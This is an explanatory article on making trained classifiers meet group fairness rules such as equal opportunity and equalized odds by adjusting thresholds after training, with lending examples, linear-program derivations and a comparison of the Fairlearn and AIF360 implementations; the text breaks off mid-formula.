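# Making a trained classifier fairer by adjusting its decisions, and what happens when priorities change

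## Scores, thresholds and group fairness rules

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into classes, usually two, such as applicants who will repay a loan and those who will not. Machine-learning classifiers learn the procedure from past cases, and banks, employers, hospitals and courts use them to help decide about people. Such a classifier can make more mistakes, or more serious ones, about one race or sex than about another. To address this, researchers have proposed group fairness rules, which are statistical conditions that require some rate to be equal across groups. An organization can meet such a rule by post-processing, which means changing how a trained model's outputs become decisions, without retraining the model. It can also build the rule into training. The choice between these two methods matters a good deal if the rule later changes.

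### One lender, one score

Suppose a lender has a file of past loans that records facts about each borrower, such as income and credit history, and the outcome $Y$, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. To train a model on this file, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The model then turns a new applicant's facts into a score $R$ between 0 and 1, which the lender reads as how likely the applicant is to repay. Repayment is the "positive" outcome here. Many analysts instead predict default and label that the positive, which swaps the names of the errors below. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes this as a frequent source of confusion.

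The lender usually turns the score into a decision with a threshold $t$: the decision $\hat{Y}$ is 1 (approve) if $R > t$ and 0 (refuse) otherwise. The choice of $t$ depends on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. Suppose a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses four. An applicant with score $r$ then brings in $r - 4(1-r)$ units on average, which is above zero only when $r$ exceeds 0.8. Funding a defaulter is four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid, and this ratio between the two kinds of error is called the cost ratio. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, studied American credit scores with a break-even point of 82% repayment, which gives a similar ratio of about 4.6.

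With two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, there are four kinds of case. The table covers 1,000 fictional applicants from each of two groups, $a$ and $b$, with a threshold of 0.8 for everyone.

| | Group $a$ | Group $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 540 | 270 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 60 | 130 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 60 | 30 |
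| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 340 | 570 |

A lender cannot tell from its own records whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The data that Hardt and colleagues used avoid this problem because they record whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account known to the credit agency.

The true positive rate, $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1)$, is the classifier's approval rate among people who would repay. The bar means "among those with". The rate is 540 out of 600 (90%) for group $a$ and 270 out of 400 (67.5%) for group $b$. The false positive rate, $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0)$, is the approval rate among people who would default. It is 60 out of 400 (15%) for group $a$ and 30 out of 600 (5%) for group $b$.

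### The rules

The groups are the values of a protected attribute $A$, across which the lender or the law measures fairness. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Deleting $A$ from the data often does little, because many features that are each weakly related to it can together predict it well. *Classification* gives the example of inferring gender from browsing history. The base rate of a group, $\Pr(Y=1 \mid A)$, is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive, here 60% in group $a$ and 40% in group $b$.

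Demographic parity means equal rates of positive decisions across groups:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b).$$

The lender violates demographic parity because it approves 60% of group $a$ and 30% of group $b$. Hardt and colleagues objected that a lender can satisfy this rule by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. They also objected that when base rates differ, the rule excludes even a perfect predictor, which approves exactly the people who will repay.

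They proposed two replacements that a perfect predictor always satisfies. Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates, so that people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b).$$

Equalized odds adds the same demand for people who would default, so that both rates must match:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

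The lender fails equal opportunity because its true positive rates differ by 22.5 percentage points between groups. It fails equalized odds because of that gap and a 10-point gap in false positive rates. Real policies seldom require exact equality. They set a tolerance $\epsilon$, the largest gap allowed between groups.

A lender cannot simply satisfy everything and stop worrying about which rule is in force. Any group's approval rate is a blend of its two error-related rates, weighted by its base rate $p$:

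$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1) = \text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p),$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose the lender achieved equalized odds exactly, with 90% and 15% in both groups. Approvals would then come to 60% in group $a$ and 45% in group $b$. The gap is $(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$ times the difference in base rates, so it vanishes only if the base rates agree or if the decisions are useless, with repayers no likelier than defaulters to get a loan. A lender that has tuned its decisions to equalized odds and then receives an order for demographic parity therefore has work to do.

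### Unequal errors from an honest score

It would be natural to suspect that the score behind the first table is skewed against group $b$. It is not, at least in one important sense:

| Score | Group $a$: applicants | of whom repay | Group $b$: applicants | of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 540 | 300 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 150 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 350 | 35 | 550 | 55 |

In both groups, 90% of the people scored 0.9 repay, as do 50% of those scored 0.5 and 10% of those scored 0.1. The score is therefore calibrated, meaning that the share of people with the positive outcome at each score is about equal to the score. The lender also applies the same threshold to everyone. The true positive rates still differ because repayers in group $b$ more often score below the threshold (130 of 400, against 60 of 600 in group $a$). In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies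 and Goel (2018) explain why two groups whose risks have different spreads will usually have different error rates under one threshold. The threshold determines what happens to people at the margin, while an error rate averages over everyone on one side of it.

This can happen even when base rates are equal. Suppose a group $c$ has the same 60% base rate as group $a$, but the lender knows so little about its members that they all get a score of 0.6. The score is calibrated, but nobody clears 0.8, so the true positive rate is zero. A bank could arrange this deliberately. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe one that scores applicants by neighborhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. It turns away creditworthy people in poorer areas, yet its scores pass a calibration check. The philosophical paper *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, however, argues that even a plainly fair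 and optimal predictor can have unequal error rates when base rates are equal. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that when base rates differ, a calibrated score cannot equalize both the average score of repayers and the average score of defaulters across groups unless it predicts perfectly.

Real credit scores behave much like the fictional ones. Hardt and colleagues compared four racial and ethnic groups using 301,536 scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. With a single cutoff of 620, among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. The researchers also calculated that, for a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, a single threshold would keep 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures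 come from one dataset and one cost ratio, but they show that switching rules can itself be expensive.

### Where a lender can intervene

A lender that wants to close such gaps can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing transforms or reweights the records before training starts. In-processing makes the algorithm take account of the fairness rule while it fits the parameters. Post-processing leaves the trained model as it is and changes how its scores are turned into decisions. These are the common names, used in a survey by Vidal and Ferry (2026), *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*.

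In the running example, the lender can adjust its decisions quickly by lowering the threshold to 0.4 for group $b$ alone. It then approves 150 more people, half of whom repay. Group $b$'s true positive rate rises to 86.25% and its false positive rate to 17.5%. The gaps between the groups in both rates are now under four percentage points, within a tolerance of five. Approval rates still differ, at 60% and 45%, so demographic parity still fails. The lender's profit falls from 450 units to 225 because the extra loans lose money at the assumed cost ratio. Making both error rates exactly equal would generally require randomizing the decisions for some applicants, as the 2016 equalized-odds algorithm does.

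Intervening in the training works by way of a constraint. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the fewest errors. A constraint is a further condition on the winner, for instance that the gap in true positive rates stay within five points. According to Vidal and Ferry, engineers who train models by gradient methods, that is, by many small corrections, typically enforce fairness constraints through a Lagrangian or a similar penalty. The trick is to replace the prohibition with a price. Training then minimizes

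$$\text{errors} + \lambda \, (\text{gap} - \epsilon),$$

where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the adjustable price on breaking the constraint and never falls below zero.

Suppose the tolerance is a gap of 5 points, and training can produce either a model with 10 errors per hundred cases and a gap of 20 points or one with 12 errors and a gap of 5. If each point of excess gap adds a penalty of 0.1 errors, the first model's total is 10 + 1.5 = 11.5, which is lower than the second's 12, so training selects the first. If the penalty is 0.2, the first model's total rises to 13 and training selects the second. The right penalty doesn't have to be known in advance, because the algorithm can raise it while the gap exceeds the tolerance and lower it when the gap is smaller. The final parameters are fitted to one fairness rule at one tolerance.

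### When the rule changes

Rules do change, and those for American lenders have changed in the past year. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, which challenge a practice for its unjustified effect on a protected group, regardless of intent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer finance, eliminated or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over those changes on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organizations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd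 Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports two suits against the rollback, so a court may still reverse it.

Disparate-impact law prohibits only unjustified differences between groups, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, so the lender has to decide which rate to compare across groups, how much difference to tolerate, and where to set the score threshold. If the law changes, these choices may have to change too. The lender would also have to revisit them if it decided, after a bad year, that a default is six times as costly as a lost customer rather than four times.

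In each case the lender already has a trained model, and researchers disagree about whether it can still be used. Hardt and colleagues favor keeping the model as it is and using its score and the applicant's group to make decisions that satisfy the rule. Vidal and Ferry hold that building the rule into training generally gives the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which is a reason to retrain when the rule changes. Others would train the model from the outset so that its operator can later adjust it to rules nobody has chosen yet. Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that equal error rates are the right goal, and would usually have the lender estimate each applicant's risk as accurately as it can and treat equally risky people alike.

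## How equalized-odds post-processing works

Hardt and colleagues keep the existing model and search for the best decision rule that satisfies equalized odds. In the simplest case, the search has four unknowns and can be drawn on a two-dimensional graph.

### The derived predictor

A derived predictor is a decision rule that uses only the model's output and the protected attribute, and may be randomized. Hardt and colleagues write it $\tilde{Y}$ to distinguish it from the model's own decision $\hat{Y}$. They formally require that, given the score $R$ and the group $A$, $\tilde{Y}$ does not depend on the person's other features. Two applicants from the same group with the same score have the same chance of a loan, because income and credit history affect the decision only through the score.

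This restriction keeps the data requirements small. To fit the rule, the organization needs a sample of cases with the model's output, the group and the true outcome for each. It doesn't need the features or the model's inner workings, which a vendor may keep secret. To apply the rule to a new person, it needs the model's output and the person's group, and using the group can be a legal problem.

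If the model's decisions are only yes or no and there are two groups, the sample can be summarized by eight counts, one for each combination of decision, group and outcome. Hardt and colleagues assume the sample is large enough to treat the rates calculated from these counts as exact.

Equalized odds is easy to satisfy if nothing else matters. A lender that refuses everyone satisfies it, because its true and false positive rates are zero in every group. The method therefore also needs a loss for each kind of error, and it looks for the derived predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy equalized odds.

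### Four probabilities for a yes/no model

Suppose first that the model gives only a yes or a no. For each group $g$, the new rule then approves people the model accepted with probability $k_g$ (k for "keep") and people the model refused with probability $s_g$ (s for "switch"). Setting $k_g = 1$ and $s_g = 0$ leaves the model's decisions unchanged. With two groups, four such probabilities describe any possible derived predictor.

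The new error rates follow directly. Among people who would default, the model accepts a share $\text{FPR}_g$, of whom the new rule approves a fraction $k_g$, and it refuses the rest, of whom the new rule approves a fraction $s_g$. The same goes for people who would repay:

$$\text{FPR}'_g = k_g\,\text{FPR}_g + s_g\,(1-\text{FPR}_g), \qquad \text{TPR}'_g = k_g\,\text{TPR}_g + s_g\,(1-\text{TPR}_g).$$

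We can plot each group's decisions as a single point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Refusing everyone puts the group at $(0,0)$, and approving everyone puts it at $(1,1)$. Following the model gives $(\text{FPR}_g, \text{TPR}_g)$, and reversing all its decisions gives $(1-\text{FPR}_g,\ 1-\text{TPR}_g)$. Any other setting of the two probabilities gives a weighted average of these four points. The reachable points therefore fill the parallelogram with these four corners, which is their convex hull.

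Each group has its own parallelogram. Equalized odds means that both groups sit at the same point, so the lender has to pick a point where the parallelograms overlap. To find the cheapest one, let $w_g$ be the group's share of all applicants, $p_g$ its base rate and $c$ the cost ratio. The problem is then to minimize

$$\sum_g w_g \left[\, c\,(1-p_g)\,\text{FPR}'_g + p_g\,(1-\text{TPR}'_g) \right]$$

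subject to

$$\text{FPR}'_a = \text{FPR}'_b, \qquad \text{TPR}'_a = \text{TPR}'_b, \qquad 0 \le k_g, s_g \le 1.$$

This is a linear program because the quantity being minimized and all the conditions involve only weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software solves such problems almost instantly. At least one best solution always lies at a corner of the permitted region, so one can solve a small case by hand by checking the corners.

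### A worked example

A second fictional lender has two equally large groups of applicants, A and B. Half of each group would repay. The model's false and true positive rates are 0.2 and 0.8 in group A, and 0.1 and 0.6 in group B. The lender counts both kinds of error equally ($c = 1$), so it wants as few errors as possible. It currently misclassifies 20% of group A and 25% of group B, or 22.5% overall.

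Both groups' rates have to change, because neither group can reach the other's current rates. At group B's false positive rate of 0.1, group A can reach a true positive rate of at most 0.4, while group B's is 0.6. At group A's false positive rate of 0.2, group B can reach only about 0.64, while group A's is 0.8.

The upper edge of group A's parallelogram begins as a line from $(0,0)$ to $(0.2, 0.8)$, with slope 4. Group B's upper edge rises to $(0.1, 0.6)$ and then runs on to $(1,1)$ with slope $0.4/0.9 = 4/9$. The two edges cross where

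$$4x = 0.6 + \tfrac{4}{9}(x - 0.1),$$

which gives $x = 0.15625$ and a height of $0.625$. Above the diagonal, the overlap is a triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(0.15625, 0.625)$ and $(1,1)$. With base rates of one half, the error rate is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TPR} + \text{FPR})$. That is 50% at the first and last corners and about 26.6% at the middle one, so the middle one is the best common point.

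The four probabilities follow from the position of that point. For group A, it lies 78.125% of the way from $(0,0)$ to the model's own point, so $k_\text{A} = 0.78125$ and $s_\text{A} = 0$: the lender turns 21.875% of the model's acceptances into refusals, chosen at random. For group B, it lies 6.25% of the way from the model's own point to $(1,1)$. The lender keeps all the acceptances there and turns 6.25% of the refusals into acceptances, also at random. With 3,200 applicants in each group, the counts come out as whole numbers:

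| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 1,280 | 1,000 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Would repay, refused | 320 | 600 | 640 | 600 |
| Would default, approved | 320 | 250 | 160 | 250 |
| Would default, refused | 1,280 | 1,350 | 1,440 | 1,350 |
| Errors | 640 | 850 | 800 | 850 |

The overall error rate rises from 22.5% to about 26.6%. Most of the extra errors fall on group A, where 280 people who would have repaid lose their loans. Group B's error rate also rises, from 25% to 26.6%. The lender gives 130 new loans in group B to people picked at random from those the model refused, so 90 of them default and 40 repay.

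The answer also depends on the cost ratio $c$. The middle corner stays the best one as long as $c$ lies between $4/9$ and 4, the slopes of the two edges that meet there. If the lender decides that a default is five times as bad as a lost customer, then without a fairness rule it would stop lending to group A but keep the model's acceptances in group B, where 960 repayers still outweigh 160 defaulters. Under equalized odds, its best option is to refuse everybody. The result is this drastic because the lender has only the model's yes-or-no decisions. It can't become a little stricter by approving only the best of the accepted applicants, because those decisions don't show who they are.

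### Scores and ROC curves

A score preserves that information. As the lender lowers the threshold on the score, it approves more people, and its true and false positive rates both rise. Plotting these two rates against each other for every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Each group has its own curve, and if the curves coincide at every threshold, the score satisfies equalized odds without adjustment.

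The first section's lender, with groups $a$ and $b$, had a score with three values: 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Apart from refusing or approving everyone, it has two possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Group $a$: FPR, TPR | Group $b$: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15%, 90% | 5%, 67.5% |
| 0.4 | 21.25%, 94.2% | 17.5%, 86.25% |

No pair of fixed thresholds, one for each group, puts both groups at the same point unless the lender refuses or approves everyone. A finer score would give smoother curves, but fixed thresholds could still equalize both rates only where the curves cross. Hardt and colleagues note that the curves may cross only at their ends, or may cross at a point that is a poor trade-off between the two kinds of error.

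The lender can also choose between thresholds at random. If it uses one threshold for a group with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$, the group's expected rates lie on the straight line between the two corresponding points on its curve. Mixing thresholds this way lets the lender reach every point in the curve's convex hull. The points it can reach for all groups are those that lie in every group's hull.

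For the first lender, the upper edges of the two hulls cross at a false positive rate of 13.3% and a true positive rate of 80%. In group $b$, this point is two thirds of the way from the 0.8 threshold's point to the 0.4 threshold's point. The lender therefore approves everyone who scored 0.9, approves those who scored 0.5 with probability $2/3$ and refuses the rest. In group $a$, it approves those who scored 0.9 with probability $8/9$ and refuses everyone else. Both groups then have the same two rates. At this lender's cost ratio of four, profit is about 267 units, down from 450 with no fairness rule. That is still more than the 225 units from the first section's cruder fix, a fixed threshold of 0.4 for group $b$, which also left gaps of up to four points between the groups.

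Hardt and colleagues show that one never needs to mix more than two thresholds in a group, because any point in a flat region bounded by a curve lies on a straight line between two points of the curve. With a lower threshold $\underline{t}_g$ and an upper one $\overline{t}_g$, the rule for group $g$ is

$$\Pr(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid R=r, A=g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r > \overline{t}_g \\ q_g & \text{if } \underline{t}_g < r \le \overline{t}_g \\ 0 & \text{if } r \le \underline{t}_g. \end{cases}$$

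Only people whose scores fall between the thresholds face a coin toss, with a chance $q_g$ of approval.

At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can reach is the lowest of their hull edges. The group that sets this limit can change with the false positive rate. For the first lender, it is group $a$ below 13.3% and group $b$ above. If the curves are smooth and bulge upward throughout, the limiting group needs only one fixed threshold, because the chosen point lies on its curve. A group whose curve passes above that point needs the coin toss, which makes its decisions less accurate than the score would allow.

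For smooth curves, the hulls have curved edges and the problem is no longer a linear program, so Hardt and colleagues find the best point with a numerical search. In practice an organization has a finite sample, so each curve is a chain of straight segments and the program is linear again. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, solve a linear program of this kind, with each group's two rates as the unknowns. They first choose the target rates, then look for thresholds that produce them. Usually many pairs of thresholds would produce these rates, and they pick the mixture that changes the fewest original decisions on average.

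Jiang and Dobriban's method also covers predictive parity, the rule that approved people should be equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to. That likelihood is a ratio of sums of the two rates, so the condition isn't linear. They therefore fix a value, require every group's likelihood to be close to it, and solve the resulting linear program, then repeat this for a grid of values.

### Why equal opportunity needs no coin toss

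Equal opportunity requires only that the groups have the same true positive rate, so their points on the graph must be at the same height but can be at different distances from the left edge. A continuous ROC curve rises from 0 to 1, so it passes through every height. The lender can therefore pick a common true positive rate and read off the one threshold that produces it for each group.

The last step is to choose the common rate. Hardt and colleagues show that the loss is a convex function of this rate, so its graph is shaped like a bowl, and a ternary search can find the bottom quickly. The search compares the loss at two points that divide the range into thirds, discards the outer third next to the point with the higher loss, and repeats.

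The argument assumes that the curve is continuous, but the first lender's is not, because its score takes only three values. The lender's most profitable common true positive rate is 67.5%, which group $b$ already has at the threshold of 0.8. To bring group $a$ down from 90%, the lender would like to raise that group's threshold slightly, but 600 people share the score of 0.9, so it has to approve three quarters of them by lot. Profit is then 375 units, against 267 under equalized odds. With a finer score, the lender could use a higher fixed threshold for group $a$ instead of a lottery.

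### The software

Researchers now treat this post-processing as a standard component. For example, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) first uses it to equalize error rates, then changes the stakes of the decision. Two free software packages, Fairlearn and AIF360, implement it, but they differ in ways that affect the result.

ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the Python package Fairlearn, works on scores. The user supplies a model, chooses a fairness rule and an objective, and passes in the features, outcomes and groups for a sample of cases. By default, the tool trains the supplied model first. An organization that wants to keep its existing model has to set the `prefit` option.

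For rules about a single rate, the tool tries every threshold in every group and selects the common rate with the best overall result. The user guide demonstrates this with a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will be readmitted to hospital, under a rule that true positive rates must be equal for women and men. The tool gives women a positive prediction if they score above 0.110 and, with probability 0.371, if they score between 0.096 and 0.110. It gives men a positive prediction if they score above 0.104 and, with probability 0.002, if they score between 0.099 and 0.104. As with the first lender, the randomization is needed because fixed thresholds rarely match the rates exactly in a finite sample.

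For equalized odds, ThresholdOptimizer searches a grid of false positive rates, with 1,000 points by default. At each one it finds the highest true positive rate that every group can reach, and it keeps the best combination. If a group's curve passes above the chosen point, the tool moves the group straight down to that point, toward the diagonal where purely random decisions lie. It does this by ignoring the score in some share of cases and deciding those at random, with a fixed probability of a positive prediction. In the guide's example, where the groups are defined by race, it ignores the scores of a randomly chosen 44.5% of Asian patients and gives them a positive prediction with probability 0.511. An Asian patient's chance of a positive prediction therefore ranges from about 23% at the lowest possible score to about 78% at the highest. For patients in the category "Other", the tool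 never ignores the score.

The two-threshold rule of Hardt and colleagues could reach the same pair of rates for Asian patients while randomizing decisions only for those with scores in some middle band. This rule and Fairlearn's satisfy equalized odds equally well, because equalized odds concerns only a group's overall rates. They differ in which patients get randomized decisions, and an organization that uses Fairlearn accepts the package's method for this, perhaps without noticing.

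IBM's AIF360 toolkit implements the yes/no version. Its documentation describes the method as a linear program that finds the probabilities with which to change the model's labels. The code, *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), uses the same four unknowns as the worked example above and requires each rate to be exactly equal across groups. It handles two groups at a time, called privileged and unprivileged. Because it starts from labels, it does not use any score behind them.

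AIF360 minimizes the false positive rate minus the true positive rate, summed over the two groups. In the worked example, this gives the same answer as minimizing errors because half of each group would repay, but the two can differ in other cases. AIF360 gives a one-point rise in the false positive rate the same weight as a one-point fall in the true positive rate. If only 10% of applicants would repay, there are nine defaulters for every repayer, so the rise creates nine times as many errors as the fall.

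Neither package lets the user set a cost ratio for equalized odds, although the original method allows any costs. According to Fairlearn's reference page, the only objectives available with this rule are accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Fairlearn accepts a tolerance for its other rules but not for this one. A lender that decided defaults were six times as costly as lost customers would have to write its own version of the program, which is not hard.

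AIF360 applies the probabilities to a whole batch of decisions at once. It takes all the people in a group whom the model accepted, shuffles them, multiplies their number by the probability of a reversal, rounds down, and reverses that many decisions. It treats refusals the same way. In a large batch, the result is very close to what the linear program prescribes. But if the second lender processed its applicants one at a time, the code would multiply one accepted applicant from group A by 21.875% and round down to zero. It would never change a decision, and the lender would keep its original, unequal error rates.

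### Reject-option classification

An older post-processing method, reject-option classification, changes only decisions near the threshold and does not randomize them. Its name comes from systems that decline to classify uncertain cases and pass them on, for instance to a human expert. In the fairness version, people whose scores fall within a band around the threshold get the favorable outcome if they belong to the disadvantaged group and the unfavorable one if they belong to the advantaged group. Everyone outside the band keeps the model's decision.

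A course text, *Post-processing Algorithms*, works through a case with six citizens and four noncitizens. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the model selects all six citizens and one noncitizen. Two people from each group have scores in the band from 0.3 to 0.7. The method refuses those two citizens and selects those two noncitizens, so it selects four of six citizens and three of four noncitizens overall. The gap in selection rates shrinks from 75 percentage points to about 8 and now favors noncitizens. Errors against the recorded outcomes rise from one to three.

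Whether those are really errors depends on what the outcomes record. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, designed the method for data in which the outcomes are biased decisions, such as past university admissions. They assume that a decision maker first judged each person on merit and then added or subtracted a fixed amount depending on the person's group. This would seldom have changed the result for very strong or very weak candidates, so the suspect decisions should lie near the threshold. Hardt and colleagues take the recorded outcome as the truth, which suits loan repayment data better than admissions decisions.

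The band amounts to one fixed threshold per group. In the ten-person example, noncitizens need a score above 0.3 and citizens need one above 0.7. Only the band's width can be adjusted, and a single adjustment can generally close a gap in one rate but not in two. The band therefore suits demographic parity, the target in the course text, better than equalized odds. AIF360 includes a version that also varies the band's position. By default, it searches 100 thresholds and 50 band widths for a combination that keeps the difference in selection rates within five percentage points.

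## The case for adjusting decisions afterwards

Supporters of post-processing want to separate the factual question of whether an applicant will repay from the policy question of whom to lend to at a given risk. The lender would first train the most accurate score it can, with no fairness rule in the training, and only then choose a fairness rule, a tolerance and a cost ratio. If any of these choices changes, the lender recalculates its thresholds and keeps its model. Hardt and colleagues supported this position by proving that, with a good enough score, working in this order does not make the decisions any worse.

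### One score for every rule

The proof concerns an ideal score, which gives each person the true probability of the positive outcome given everything in the data:

$$R^*(x,a) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid X=x, A=a),$$

where $X$ stands for the person's features. This is a stricter standard than calibration. Group $c$'s uniform score of 0.6 in the first section was calibrated, but an ideal score would also use whatever in those people's records separates the good risks from the bad.

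Hardt and colleagues proved that no classifier satisfying a given fairness rule, even one trained specially for it, has a lower expected loss than the best derived predictor satisfying that rule. A derived predictor uses only $R^*$ and $A$. The result holds for any cost ratio and any fairness rule that depends only on the joint distribution of decisions, groups and true outcomes in the population. Such rules include demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, with or without a tolerance.

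To prove this, suppose a rival has built the best possible fair classifier, $f(X,A)$. The lender can imitate it using only an applicant's group $a$ and ideal score $r$. For each applicant, the lender picks a random record from the same group with the same ideal score, and gives the applicant the decision $f$ makes on that record. If $f$ approves 60% of the people in group $a$ who score 0.7, the imitation approves each of them with probability 0.6. It does as well as $f$ even if $f$ approves the ones with long credit histories, because the score already reflects whatever their histories reveal about repayment, and everyone who scores 0.7 has a 70% chance of repaying. The imitation therefore has the same true positive rate, false positive rate and loss as $f$ in every group.

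This reasoning does not hold for an imperfect score. Among people whom an ordinary model scores 0.7, those with long histories may repay more often than the rest, and a classifier trained with the fairness rule could use that difference. Researchers have constructed cases in which post-processing loses accuracy for this reason, so how well it works depends heavily on how close real scores come to the ideal.

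Hardt and colleagues measured how close a real score $R$ comes to the ideal one. Write $S_{g,y}(t)$ for the share of people in group $g$ with true outcome $y$ whose real score is above $t$, and $S^*_{g,y}(t)$ for the share whose ideal score is above $t$. The distance between the two scores is then

$$d(R,R^*) = \max_{g,\,y}\ \sup_t\ \bigl|S_{g,y}(t) - S^*_{g,y}(t)\bigr|.$$

To find it, one would set the same threshold on both scores, compare the shares of people who pass it among the repayers and among the defaulters of each group, and take the largest difference at any threshold. If no error costs more than one unit, the best equalized-odds rule derived from $R$ has an expected loss of at most

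$$\text{loss of the best equalized-odds rule} + 2\sqrt{2}\; d(R,R^*).$$

The same bound holds for equal opportunity. Its constant depends on how far the groups' common point on the graph of false and true positive rates can move when the real score replaces the ideal one. Each rate changes by at most $d$, so each group's point moves by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$. The points may move in different directions, but the lender can bring them together again by mixing random approvals into one group and random refusals into the other. The new common point is then within $2d$ of the ideal one. The loss rises by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times that distance, so by at most $2\sqrt{2}\,d$.

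With a distance of one percentage point, the bound allows about 2.8 extra errors per hundred cases, which is a lot for a lender that misclassifies 20 per hundred. No one can calculate the distance for a real score, because the ideal score is unknown. But the condition is milder than it looks, because it compares only distributions within groups, and two scores can differ for many individuals while their distributions match. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), a comparison of 11,000 trained models, suggests that good standard methods probably come close to the ideal on ordinary tables of personal data.

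### Comparing policies before adopting one

If every rule uses the same score, a lender can work out the effects of each rule before adopting any of them, a practice called scenario analysis. This requires the distribution of scores in each group, the repayment rate at each score and the size of each group. These are aggregate figures, so an auditor could do the calculation without seeing anyone's file.

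In the simplest case, the cost ratio changes and no fairness rule applies. Cruz and Hardt show that if a score is calibrated within each group, the best threshold is $c/(1+c)$ for every group, where $c$ is the cost ratio. If a lender decides that a default is six times as bad as a lost customer, rather than four times, its best threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.86.

The credit-score study by Hardt and colleagues was a scenario analysis of fairness rules. The scoring formula is proprietary, so the researchers could not have retrained the model if they had wanted to. They calculated the best thresholds under five policies, for the lender that breaks even at 82% repayment:

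| Policy | What must be equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| One threshold | The threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | 69.8% |

Under maximum profit, as with one threshold, Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than others did. Demographic parity reversed this. Equal opportunity cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity, and its thresholds fell between those of demographic parity and maximum profit. Equalized odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity. The scores predicted default most accurately for white people, and equalized odds requires the lender to give up that extra accuracy.

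These percentages are a poor forecast for any actual lender. Hardt and colleagues counted trouble on any account as default, so the default rate at the cutoff score of 620 is 18% in their data, while the chance of default on an individual new loan is about 2%. They chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly.

The order of the policies can change too. The lender from the first section, with groups $a$ and $b$, can calculate the entries in the next table from its three-valued score. Each entry is the highest possible profit under a policy, in units, if a default costs two, four or six times what a repaid loan earns.

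| Policy | Cost ratio 2 | Cost ratio 4 | Cost ratio 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 630 | 450 | 270 |
| Equal opportunity | 538 | 375 | 225 |
| Equalized odds | 533 | 267 | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 450 | 300 | 180 |

At a cost ratio of two, equalized odds costs the lender much less than demographic parity and barely more than equal opportunity. At a ratio of four, it is the most expensive rule in the table, and at a ratio of six, the lender can do no better than break even under it.

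The cost ratio also changes who is affected. At a ratio of four, the cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity is to refuse 150 people in group $a$ who scored 0.9. At a ratio of two, the lender refuses only 25 of them and approves all 150 people in group $b$ who scored 0.5. Someone who favors equal opportunity because it should bring more loans to group $b$ would want to know this before the lender adopts it. The table assumes that the same people would apply, and repay at the same rates, under every policy.

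### Settling for a small gap

The 2016 method requires exact equality. Cruz and Hardt adapted it to allow a tolerance by letting each group have its own point on the graph. Write $x_g$ and $y_g$ for group $g$'s false and true positive rates, and $D_g$ for the convex hull of its ROC curve. With $w_g$, $p_g$ and $c$ as before (the group's share of applicants, its base rate and the cost ratio), the problem is to minimize

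$$\sum_g w_g\left[\,c\,(1-p_g)\,x_g + p_g\,(1-y_g)\right]$$

subject to

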